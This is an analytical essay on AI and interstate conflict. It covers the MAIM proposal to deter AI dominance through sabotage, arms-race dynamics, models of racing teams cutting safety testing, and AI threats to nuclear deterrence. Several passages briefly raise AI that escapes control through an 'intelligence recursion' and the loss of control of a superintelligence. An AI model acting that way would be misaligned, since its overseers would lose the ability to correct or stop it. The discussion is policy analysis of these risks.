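Uncertainty can lead to war even if neither state is planning a preventive attack. Each government knows about its own secret projects but not its rival's, so both may believe they have the advantage. In the example of two states that each lose 20 dollars by fighting over 100, a state that puts its chance of winning at 75 per cent will insist on at least 55 dollars. If both are this confident, no division can satisfy them. With these losses, no peaceful split is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 140 per cent.

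When war is cheaper, a deal can become impossible even if each state overrates its chances only slightly. If robots cut the cost of fighting to 5 dollars for each side, no deal is possible once the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 110 per cent.

The two governments could in theory correct their estimates by showing each other what they have. But some AI weapons lose their value once the enemy knows about them. If a state revealed that it had found a way into its rival's air-defence network, the rival would close it. Demonstrating a drone swarm would help an opponent design countermeasures. Governments may also overestimate their own weapons, because commanders who have watched an AI planner succeed in exercises, with clean data and an opponent that behaves as expected, may think it will do as well against a real army.

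What states say about their AI weapons is unlikely to settle the matter, because a state that fears invasion may exaggerate them and one that fears sabotage may play them down. Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced, and that advanced AI could make such a campaign more convincing. Some states have reason to do both at once. Before 2003, Saddam Hussein wanted the United States to believe that he had no banned weapons, but he did not want Iran to be sure of it.

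Overconfidence can also encourage preventive attacks. An observer that trusts its own secret sabotage tools too much will underestimate what it would lose by attacking and act on weaker suspicions.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 three Americans proposed using the threat of sabotage to discourage dangerous AI projects. They were Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. That September, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja explained the reasoning behind MAIM and answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025).

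*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that sole access to superhuman AI scientists could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, and perhaps make its rivals' nuclear deterrents useless. Other states could not trust it not to use that advantage. The most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. A recursion could also produce an AI that nobody controls, so even allies of the state attempting it would have reason to worry.

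Rivals would therefore want to stop such a project, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they could. Data centres for frontier AI are too large and too hot to put underground easily, most companies' security is weak, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few vulnerable links. Rivals could do anything from covertly interfering with a company's computing to physically attacking its facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no major power will bid for dominance if each knows that its rivals could disrupt the attempt. Such sabotage would usually be preventive, although supporters often call it pre-emptive.

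MAIM depends on several conditions. A state has to notice a dangerous project in time, be able to disrupt it and be willing to accept the consequences. Its rival has to know this and understand which activities would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a crude version to emerge by itself, because intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies and prepare cyber operations against them. They think that governments could make it more stable by taking certain steps:

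- agreeing on a ladder of responses, so that mild interference comes before anything severe
- discussing which AI projects they consider unacceptable, and revising the list as the technology changes
- leaving AI projects open to disruption, because heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance
- putting data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians
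- letting rivals verify where chips are and how data centres use them

MAIM needs both better sabotage techniques, which reduce the cost of an attack in Debs and Monteiro's model, and verification, which raises the chance of detection. If an attack cost more than 45 dollars in their example, the observer would tolerate the weapon and the builder would arm without a war. Cutting the cost to 20 dollars prevents arming if the chance of detection is 80 per cent. If that chance is only 50 per cent, the same cut creates a 72 per cent chance of attack where power would otherwise have shifted peacefully.

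### Whether rivals could see enough

Arnold accepts much of MAIM's logic but thinks states would know too little about each other's AI programmes to apply it safely. A state that wrongly suspected a breakthrough could sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation, while one that missed a real breakthrough could let its rival gain a decisive advantage. If each side expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, both have a reason to attack first.

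Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States with poor information would be tempted to attack anyway, and MAIM at least includes verification. The temptation does exist either way, but governments could develop cheap and effective sabotage well before they agree to inspections of each other's data centres. Judging by the model, this order would be dangerous, because an observer whose covert operation cost only 5 dollars would act on an 11 per cent suspicion of a hidden programme. A mistaken act of sabotage would do far less harm than the invasion of Iraq did, as long as it stayed small, but such mistakes would happen more often.

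The faster a recursion runs, the harder it is for rivals to detect it in time to act. The researcher David Abecassis argues that one might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. If a state needed three months to gather intelligence, check it and get a decision from the head of government, a recursion lasting a year would leave nine months to act, but one lasting two months would finish before the decision. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that transparency measures already in place could help states agree on an earlier threshold, but this would also forbid more ordinary research.

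Abecassis, along with Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, also doubts that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. A government would therefore probably have options, but political leaders would still have to decide whether to use them against a nuclear-armed country, and they may not believe in superintelligence until very late.

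### What would count as crossing a line

Several critics say that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that one such line is recursion, and that disruption would be justified if a huge number of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation entirely by themselves. They also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no state has taken down the American power grid.

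The power grid is an imperfect comparison. A government knows when it is attacking another country's electricity supply and can avoid the risk by not attacking, but an AI company moves towards full automation gradually, and no obvious event would mark when the remaining human contribution stopped mattering. The grid's survival is also weak evidence that vague threats work, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it.

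Some vagueness could still help, since a state that knew the exact limit might go right up to it. But a threat deters only if the other side can avoid punishment by behaving differently. If Chinese leaders thought the United States might sabotage their data centres whatever they did, they would gain little by avoiding a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja propose continuing talks to clarify what each side will tolerate, and say that if these fail, the first acts of sabotage would make it clear. Debs and Monteiro's model can't settle this dispute, because it assumes that both states already know what counts as arming.

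### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, doubted that the same logic applies to MAIM. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they pointed out that a state which gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, whereas a nuclear state can keep its cities safe by not attacking.

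The model gives this objection considerable support. The builder in the example loses only the 9 dollars it spent if the observer attacks, so the threat deters it only when detection is likely. AI also earns money from civilian customers. If those sales would repay half the cost of development even after an attack, the builder would risk only 4.50 dollars, and the observer would need a 90 per cent chance of detection to deter it. If they would repay the whole cost, only certain detection could deter it.

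Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping development altogether. Threats aimed at a recursion could persuade a state to choose slower and safer methods, and a state that went ahead would have to divert money from research to protection. This more modest aim is easier to achieve, because a government may refuse to give up AI but accept limits on one way of developing it, particularly if it could keep most of the civilian benefits.

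Wildeford and Delaney had argued that retaliation would be less reliable than in the nuclear case and that attacks might be hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such criticism judges MAIM by the wrong standard, because MAIM works by disrupting the project and needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit. In the model, the observer deters arming purely by threatening to destroy the programme, which supports their point about retaliation. But an attack that nobody can trace fits poorly with their ladder of escalating warnings. If a company mistook the sabotage for a technical fault, its government would receive no warning. The government might also blame the wrong country.

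The reply also removes an argument for MAIM, because if MAIM does not work like nuclear deterrence, the long nuclear peace is no evidence that it would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts led to repeated attacks on a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Iran kept enriching uranium for years despite the threat of attack.

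### Retaliation, and whether to protect data centres

The RAND critics also called MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive" and warned that an attack based on poor intelligence could escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this view as they come to understand what superintelligence could do. But the state under attack would also have to accept it. If American officials believed that a data centre was for medical research, they would probably treat its destruction as an unprovoked attack on the United States, whatever reasons China gave. The model largely omits this danger, because it treats the cost of an attack as fixed and known in advance.

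The ladder of responses is meant to reduce the risk by starting with mild interference. This would give both governments time to talk before anything worse happened, but it would also give the target time to repair weaknesses and move its work. Later steps might then have to be more violent to have the same effect.

A state that responds to early sabotage by protecting its AI projects and refusing to negotiate does not necessarily have hostile intentions, though Hendrycks and Khoja say its rivals would have ample proof of them. It might be protecting its data centres against thieves or terrorists, or because someone had just sabotaged one. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, could create a security dilemma where each side's precautions convince the other that it is planning such a bid.

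Other strategists would rather make attacks pointless. Frelinger and Mueller's plan for a more resilient AI industry draws on what stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, combines such resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. In the model, resilience makes an effective attack so difficult that the observer prefers to live with the builder's new weapon. This avoids war without requiring good intelligence, but the balance of power still shifts. A government would accept that shift only if it expected to remain reasonably safe afterwards.

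Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If they are right, protecting data centres well could make small acts of sabotage rarer but a large war more likely. Russia's nuclear arsenal makes this threat hard to dismiss, but it also gives Russia's leaders a reason to think their country could survive a rival's lead, as long as they still trust the arsenal to work.

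## How one state's development sets off an arms race

A government that cannot stop a rival's weapons programme may decide to match it. The rival can respond in turn, and both may end up with larger forces and less money but no more safety. How readily this happens depends partly on the weapons. In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis suggested that the severity of a security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell weapons meant for attack from those meant for defence.

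### When attack is easier than defence

Whether an arms race continues depends largely on how much it costs each state to offset the other's spending. Suppose state A spends 100 dollars on forces that could attack state B. If defending is cheap, B might restore its safety by spending 50 dollars. Even if B's purchase worries A, A needs only another 25 dollars to feel safe again, B needs 12.50, and the two soon stop. If B had to spend 150 dollars, A's reply would cost 225 and B's next one about 338, and the race would continue until one of them ran out of money.

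Arms races also speed up when attackers have the advantage. If wars are short and the side that strikes first usually wins, a government can't wait for clear proof that a rival is building new weapons, because the war might be over before it could build its own.

Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. Before 1914, European leaders remembered Prussia's quick victories of 1866 and 1870 and expected attackers to win again, although machine guns and barbed wire had made defence much stronger. Jervis thought that if leaders had understood this, France and Germany could have made their borders almost impregnable, and no state would have needed to rush to mobilise.

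Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to favour attackers because the weapons keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, can be cheap enough to lose, and can approach a target in a swarm from many directions at once. In a 2016 test, American fighter jets flying at 0.6 times the speed of sound released a swarm of small Perdix drones. Drones of that size could carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but this would be enough to kill a political leader or wreck a radar antenna.

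Later writers disagree about whether drones favour attack. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope* argues that current defences cannot handle mass attacks, and that interceptor drones, the most promising answer, are still immature and too slow and short-ranged to protect a wide area. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* draws on radar engineering, signal processing and the way air defence crews work to dispute the common view that drones can beat modern air defences. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, think drones could help Taiwan sink more of an invasion fleet and disrupt its supplies, provided Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and counter China's drones.

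Whether AI weapons favour attack or defence probably depends on the target. In Ukraine, drones have mostly helped whichever side is defending its ground, because they make it very dangerous to move troops and vehicles near the front. But long-range drones have helped both sides attack airfields and power stations. A state might therefore feel safer from invasion but less safe from a surprise raid.

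### How the balance changes as arsenals grow

An arms race can change whether attack or defence has the advantage. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) begins with the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall gives little protection because an attacker can go around it, so doubling the spending to complete the wall more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian frontier partly because of cost, and in 1940 Germany invaded through Belgium.

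Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a network has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find some at random. The defender repairs the ones it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, it has 2.5. The number falls back to 1.6 at eight each and to zero at ten. AI tools that improved both sides' searches equally could therefore help attackers first and defenders later. The attacker's advantage would be shorter-lived if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

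Missile attacks on a ship seem to favour the attacker at every scale. If each defending missile has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target, then on average two missiles get through when ten attack against ten defenders, and 20 get through when 100 attack against 100. Drones might behave differently because they can hover, coordinate and engage several attackers in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might leave no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. A government in an arms race would have trouble judging whether its next thousand drones would make surprise attacks easier or harder.

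### When attack and defence look alike

A state that relies on forts can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, because forts can't be used to invade them. If it starts buying tanks, the neighbours have some warning that it may attack. Many weapons are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles looked defensive, but in 1973 they protected the troops who crossed the Suez Canal to attack Israeli positions.

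It is hard for a rival to tell whether an AI weapon is meant for defence or attack. Altmann and Sauer point out that automatic defences against missiles and mortar shells seem harmless to neighbours, yet some can also fire back at the source of an attack. A new payload or software update can change what a drone does without changing how it looks. A rival may not even be able to tell weapons work from commercial work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are closely integrated and often work identically.

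Jervis thought the situation was most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and states cannot tell whether each other's weapons are meant for attack or defence. When defence has the advantage but the weapons still look alike, as he believed was the case for most of history, peaceful states can usually coexist. States clearly cannot tell offensive AI weapons from defensive ones, so how severe the dilemma becomes will depend largely on whether AI weapons favour attack.

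### A race to copy, and to give up control

Altmann and Sauer expect an arms race because autonomous weapons are much easier to obtain than nuclear ones, which require ores, centrifuges and a large state programme. Civilian industry pays for much of the necessary research. For example, the laser sensors that let vehicles map their surroundings once cost tens of thousands of dollars, but demand from carmakers cut the price to a few hundred. The number of countries developing armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. Once a leading military fields autonomous weapons, many others could follow.

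States could also compete over how much control to give the machines. In 2016 Bob Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, said the United States would not let a machine decide to kill. But he added that the country might face a competitor more willing to delegate to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. A drone that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that does not, so each side has a reason to remove the person before the other side does.

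An arms race in AI weapons could make a later crisis more dangerous by leaving people less time to check for false alarms. Suppose two rival states' drone swarms are patrolling close together and one mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket launch. It might fire within a fraction of a second, and the other might fire back. During the Cold War, officers who received false warnings of nuclear attack had at least a few minutes to check them.

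Altmann and Sauer compare the danger to a case on Amazon in 2011, when two sellers' pricing algorithms reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. The example shows that simple programs can interact in ways nobody intended. Armed forces would have far stronger reasons than booksellers to set limits, but competition encourages them to remove limits that slow a swarm down.

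### The Dreadnought race

The best-known modern arms race began with HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship of 1906 that made older fleets obsolete, including Britain's own. It carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. Britain had more than twice as many of the older ships as Germany, so it had the most to lose. But the United States and Japan were already planning ships with similar guns. If Britain had waited, its old fleet might have become obsolete anyway, and it might have been behind in building a new one. A state that leads in conventional weapons today could have the same reason to develop AI weapons that undermine its own lead.

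Germany responded by building its own dreadnoughts, and British fear of secret construction then sped up the race. In 1909 British ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The navy had asked for six new ships and some ministers wanted only four, but after a public campaign the government agreed to eight. In the spring of 1912 Germany actually had nine. By August 1914 Britain had 29 and Germany 17, counting the faster and more lightly armoured battlecruisers.

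Historians disagree about whether the naval race between Britain and Germany helped to cause the First World War. Some argue that the German fleet threatened Britain in a way the German army could not, and pushed Britain towards France and Russia. Others point out that Germany had largely given up trying to catch Britain by 1912 and was spending more on its army. Relations between the two countries had improved by 1914, when the war began with a quarrel over Serbia. The naval race therefore seems to explain why Britain sided with France and Russia more than why war broke out. Competition between armies probably did more to cause the war, since German leaders feared how strong Russia's army would soon be.

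### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 to see whether arms races made war more likely. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Other researchers soon questioned the result. Wallace had counted each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. Paul Diehl, who combined such cases and measured military build-ups differently, reported in 1983 that only a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up led to war. Ten of the 13 wars in his data did not follow a mutual build-up. Susan Sample later found that, before the Second World War, build-ups did make disputes more likely to escalate, but she saw little sign of this in the nuclear age.

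Even a strong correlation would not show that arms races cause wars, because governments also buy weapons when they already expect to fight. The studies also rely on military spending, so they may miss a race to improve the quality of weapons. A state could replace old drones with autonomous ones and greatly alarm its neighbours without spending more. The statistics give some reason to worry about arms races, but they are little help in predicting what an AI race between nuclear powers would lead to.

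### How racing weakens safety testing

An arms race can be dangerous even if it never leads to war, because a government that thinks it is behind may do less testing to save time. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, has called military AI a race in which "speed wins". According to Lawfare, he also said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that AI systems may not do what people want.

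Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees the same pressure among AI companies. Around 2023 they sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

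*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is an 80 per cent chance that its AI works and a 20 per cent chance of disaster for everyone.

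Building a working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

Suppose two bitter enemies are racing, with *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, because a small cut in precautions improves their chance of winning too little to justify the risk. If each knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risks to compensate, and the chance of disaster is 33 per cent.

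If both teams' capabilities are public, the chance of disaster rises to 42 per cent. A team that leads by only 0.3 can then set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because if it were more careful, the other team would find it worthwhile to overtake by taking a still larger risk. The table gives the chance of disaster in this race and some variations on it.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
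|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safer when the teams are less hostile to each other, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Knowing a rival's progress sometimes lowers the danger. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters little, making capabilities public reduces the risk from 78 to 67 per cent.

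Most of the benefit of ignorance comes from teams not knowing their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams were close to this position, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less realistic now that developers test their models constantly. The more relevant comparison is between teams knowing only their own progress and knowing everyone's, and the benefit of ignorance there is smaller.

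The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* varies this assumption and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. If AI weapons gave a lasting advantage only to a side that was far ahead, governments would have less reason to gain a few weeks by skipping tests.

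Transparency may therefore reduce one danger while increasing the other. It can make a secret weapons programme easier to deter, but it can also show two governments that they are almost level and encourage both to cut corners.

### When self-interest favours restraint

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the bitterest enemies consider a disaster no worse than losing to a rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a disaster to be far worse than losing, even for such enemies. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause until they can build it safely. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both states. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

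Suppose the two states are evenly matched and the loser gets nothing. With the model's lower setting for technological uncertainty, a state that races while its rival pauses has an 82 per cent chance of winning. Racing is still not worthwhile if *C* is more than about 1.6. If both states feared a catastrophe this much, they could agree to pause and neither would have a reason to break the agreement.

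Pausing alone is much harder to justify. A state that pauses while its rival races cuts its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, but cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, because the rival will probably win and may lose control of its AI. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.9. If *C* is between the two thresholds, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause and race if it did not. If losing still gave a state 30 per cent of the value of winning, the thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

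An uneven race may be harder to stop. Suppose the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader does better to pause whatever its rival does. But its pause gives the weaker state an opportunity to catch up, and that state does better to race because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

Philip Root's RAND paper on the path to artificial general intelligence reaches a similar conclusion using a game of mutual sabotage. Playing the game repeatedly makes the rivalry worse, which is unusual because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and AI that does not follow its makers' intentions.

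These results depend on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising, and cite public letters from AI experts, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments set up after a 2023 international summit in Britain. But American policy has since moved in the other direction. According to the Belfer Center, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in 2025, and his government told officials to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI.

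In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that investors facing a very uncertain project normally gain by waiting, yet the United States and China are speeding up AI development while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a contest in which each side fears that the other will move first. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, either the two governments put *C* below the lower threshold or they do not trust each other to pause.

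The case for restraint also applies mainly to advanced AI. Losing control of a superintelligence could be as bad for the state that wins the race as for its rivals, but a faulty drone swarm would mostly harm the people near it. A government might accept that risk for a military advantage, particularly if it expected to use the swarm on foreign territory.

### What governments are building and spending

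Military budgets have been rising quickly, mostly for reasons other than AI. The table gives estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) for 2024.

| | Military spending in 2024 | Increase on 2023, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $997 billion | 5.7% |
| China | $314 billion | 7.0% |
| Russia | $149 billion | 38% |
| Europe, including Russia | $693 billion | 17% |

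For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about 1.3 per cent of its total request. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force, according to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. President Trump has since said he is creating an "AI Force" modelled on the US Space Force, as reported in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*.

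China publishes no comparable figure for military AI. The Belfer Center notes that Chinese companies must cooperate with the security services when asked, so much of the relevant research may never appear in a military budget. China's leaders plan to modernise the armed forces by 2035, partly through what they call "intelligentisation", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed unmanned aircraft, ground robots and underwater drones.

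Russia's spending reflects its war in Ukraine. President Putin said the country made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Most of these drones, like Ukraine's, need pilots. In November 2025, Russia set up a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems.

The European Union's defence research fund, worth about €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, covers many kinds of equipment. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*, describe how it supports autonomous systems, often with the help of public universities. Private investors and NATO funds have also put money into new companies such as Helsing, which makes drones and military software, and ICEYE, which operates radar satellites.

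### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that none of this amounted to an arms race. He used Wallace's definition, in which rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Wallace put ordinary growth at about 4 or 5 per cent a year and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent. By that standard, the United States and China were not in an arms race in 2024. Russia and much of Europe were increasing their spending fast enough to meet it, but mainly because of the war in Ukraine.

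Scharre also argued that military AI budgets were too small to count as an arms race, but they have grown a lot since. The Belfer Center cites estimates that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. That would be growth of about 33 per cent a year after 2023, far above Wallace's threshold. But the 2023 figure was only about 0.4 per cent of the world's military spending. In late 2025 Scharre still put AI at barely 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, and said that the two countries were really competing to adopt it.

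CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that profit drives most AI development and that the leading companies are not building weapons. The separation between commercial and military AI has weakened, however, as the Pentagon has brought these companies' models onto its classified networks. CEPA also warns that an arms race can be measured in so many ways, from research spending to the number of systems in service, that choosing the right measures can support any conclusion. Military budgets are a particularly poor measure of military AI because companies pay for most of the research. A military could greatly improve its planning or cyber operations with a model that cost it very little.

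Scharre is probably right that AI has not set off an arms race in Wallace's sense, but the competition already has some of the same effects. He warned that competitors who believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems, and Hegseth's remarks suggest that at least one of them is willing to take that risk. States can also build up their arms without accurate figures on their rivals, as Britain did when its ministers ordered eight battleships in 1909.

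### The case for a faster race

Sarah Kreps argues for getting quickly through the dangerous period before advanced AI, partly because she expects such AI to help governments predict the effects of sanctions or a blockade and understand how a rival would interpret their actions. She proposes that governments and companies keep their own systems but agree on common methods for simulating crises. Leaders who saw similar forecasts might be less likely to misread each other.

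This depends on openness as well as speed. Kreps assumes that governments could follow each other's progress through published test results and how much computing power developers use. She recognises that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that does not, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. A race makes this problem worse, because a government that fears falling behind has more reason to hide its best work.

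Brundage objects to the speed itself because faster development leaves less time to find faults. He and Kreps also disagree about how long the dangerous period will last. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that fully general AI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to the truth, that period will be short even if nobody tries to speed up development. In Powell's model, a faster shift in power also gives the declining state a stronger reason to attack.

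Kreps supports her argument with the early Cold War, when the superpowers knew little about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The Cuban crisis does not fit well, because by 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared, and the United States had said publicly that it was ahead. Many historians think this was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

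## AI development and the fear of losing nuclear retaliation

In 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles on its own territory that could reach the United States, and its leaders could not be sure that enough would survive an American attack. Both superpowers later built forces that could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker's cities. This ability to retaliate, called second-strike capability, is the basis of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed country that had fallen far behind in AI could also rely on it to deter an invasion. The country would lose this protection if a rival's AI could find its nuclear weapons or shoot them down after launch.

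### Why a few survivors are enough

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, each carrying one nuclear missile, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. On average, five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power 100, or 0.6 per cent. If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99 per cent, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives rises to 37 per cent.

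| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all of 10 | All of 100 | All of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Large nuclear forces are much safer from attack than small ones. Missile submarines are hard to find, but countries have few of them. Britain normally keeps one on patrol, so an attacker that found it would have located Britain's whole deterrent at sea.

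The table assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. This is reasonable if survival depends on individual luck, such as being under a bridge when a satellite passes, but it is a poor assumption if the attack depends on a single system. Suppose an AI has a 95 per cent chance of learning to see through the launchers' camouflage and finding all 100, and a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent.

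A shared weakness can also work against the attacker, because a decoy that fools the AI once may fool it 100 times. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has such a decoy, the attacker's chance of complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however accurate its missiles are.

### Silos and mobile launchers

States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them or building many of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is undermining the first two methods, while arms cuts since the Cold War have weakened the third. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. According to their summary in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and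 about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, firing two at each silo gives a 99 per cent chance of destroying any one silo, but only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all of 200. Firing three at each raises the chance of destroying them all to 82 per cent. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, explains that attackers used to be limited to two warheads per silo, because one explosion could wreck the next incoming warhead, but that greater accuracy has largely solved this problem. Halving the average miss also lets an attacker use a warhead with an eighth of the explosive power, which would kill fewer civilians and might make leaders more willing to attack.

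These calculations assume that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. The improvement came mainly from better guidance, not AI. But as silos become less safe, states depend more on mobile weapons, and AI may be better suited to finding those.

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that can hide in tunnels or under netting. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can examine. They think photographs from military parades could help train an AI to recognise the trucks in that data.

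The attacker must then hit a truck that may have moved. At 30 kilometres an hour, a truck can travel five kilometres in ten minutes, which puts it anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. A five-minute missile flight would shrink the circle to about 20 square kilometres. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, estimated that covering the area one launcher could reach during a ten-minute flight would take three of the larger American submarine warheads or five of the smaller ones. One or two nuclear cruise missiles might be enough if fired from nearby, and even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away. But the defender would probably notice such forces gathering near its borders.

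No public evidence shows that any state can track all of a major rival's launchers, but the United States has reason to worry about its own. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats it as an open question whether American mobile missile launchers can survive under Chinese surveillance, although those launchers carry conventional rather than nuclear missiles.

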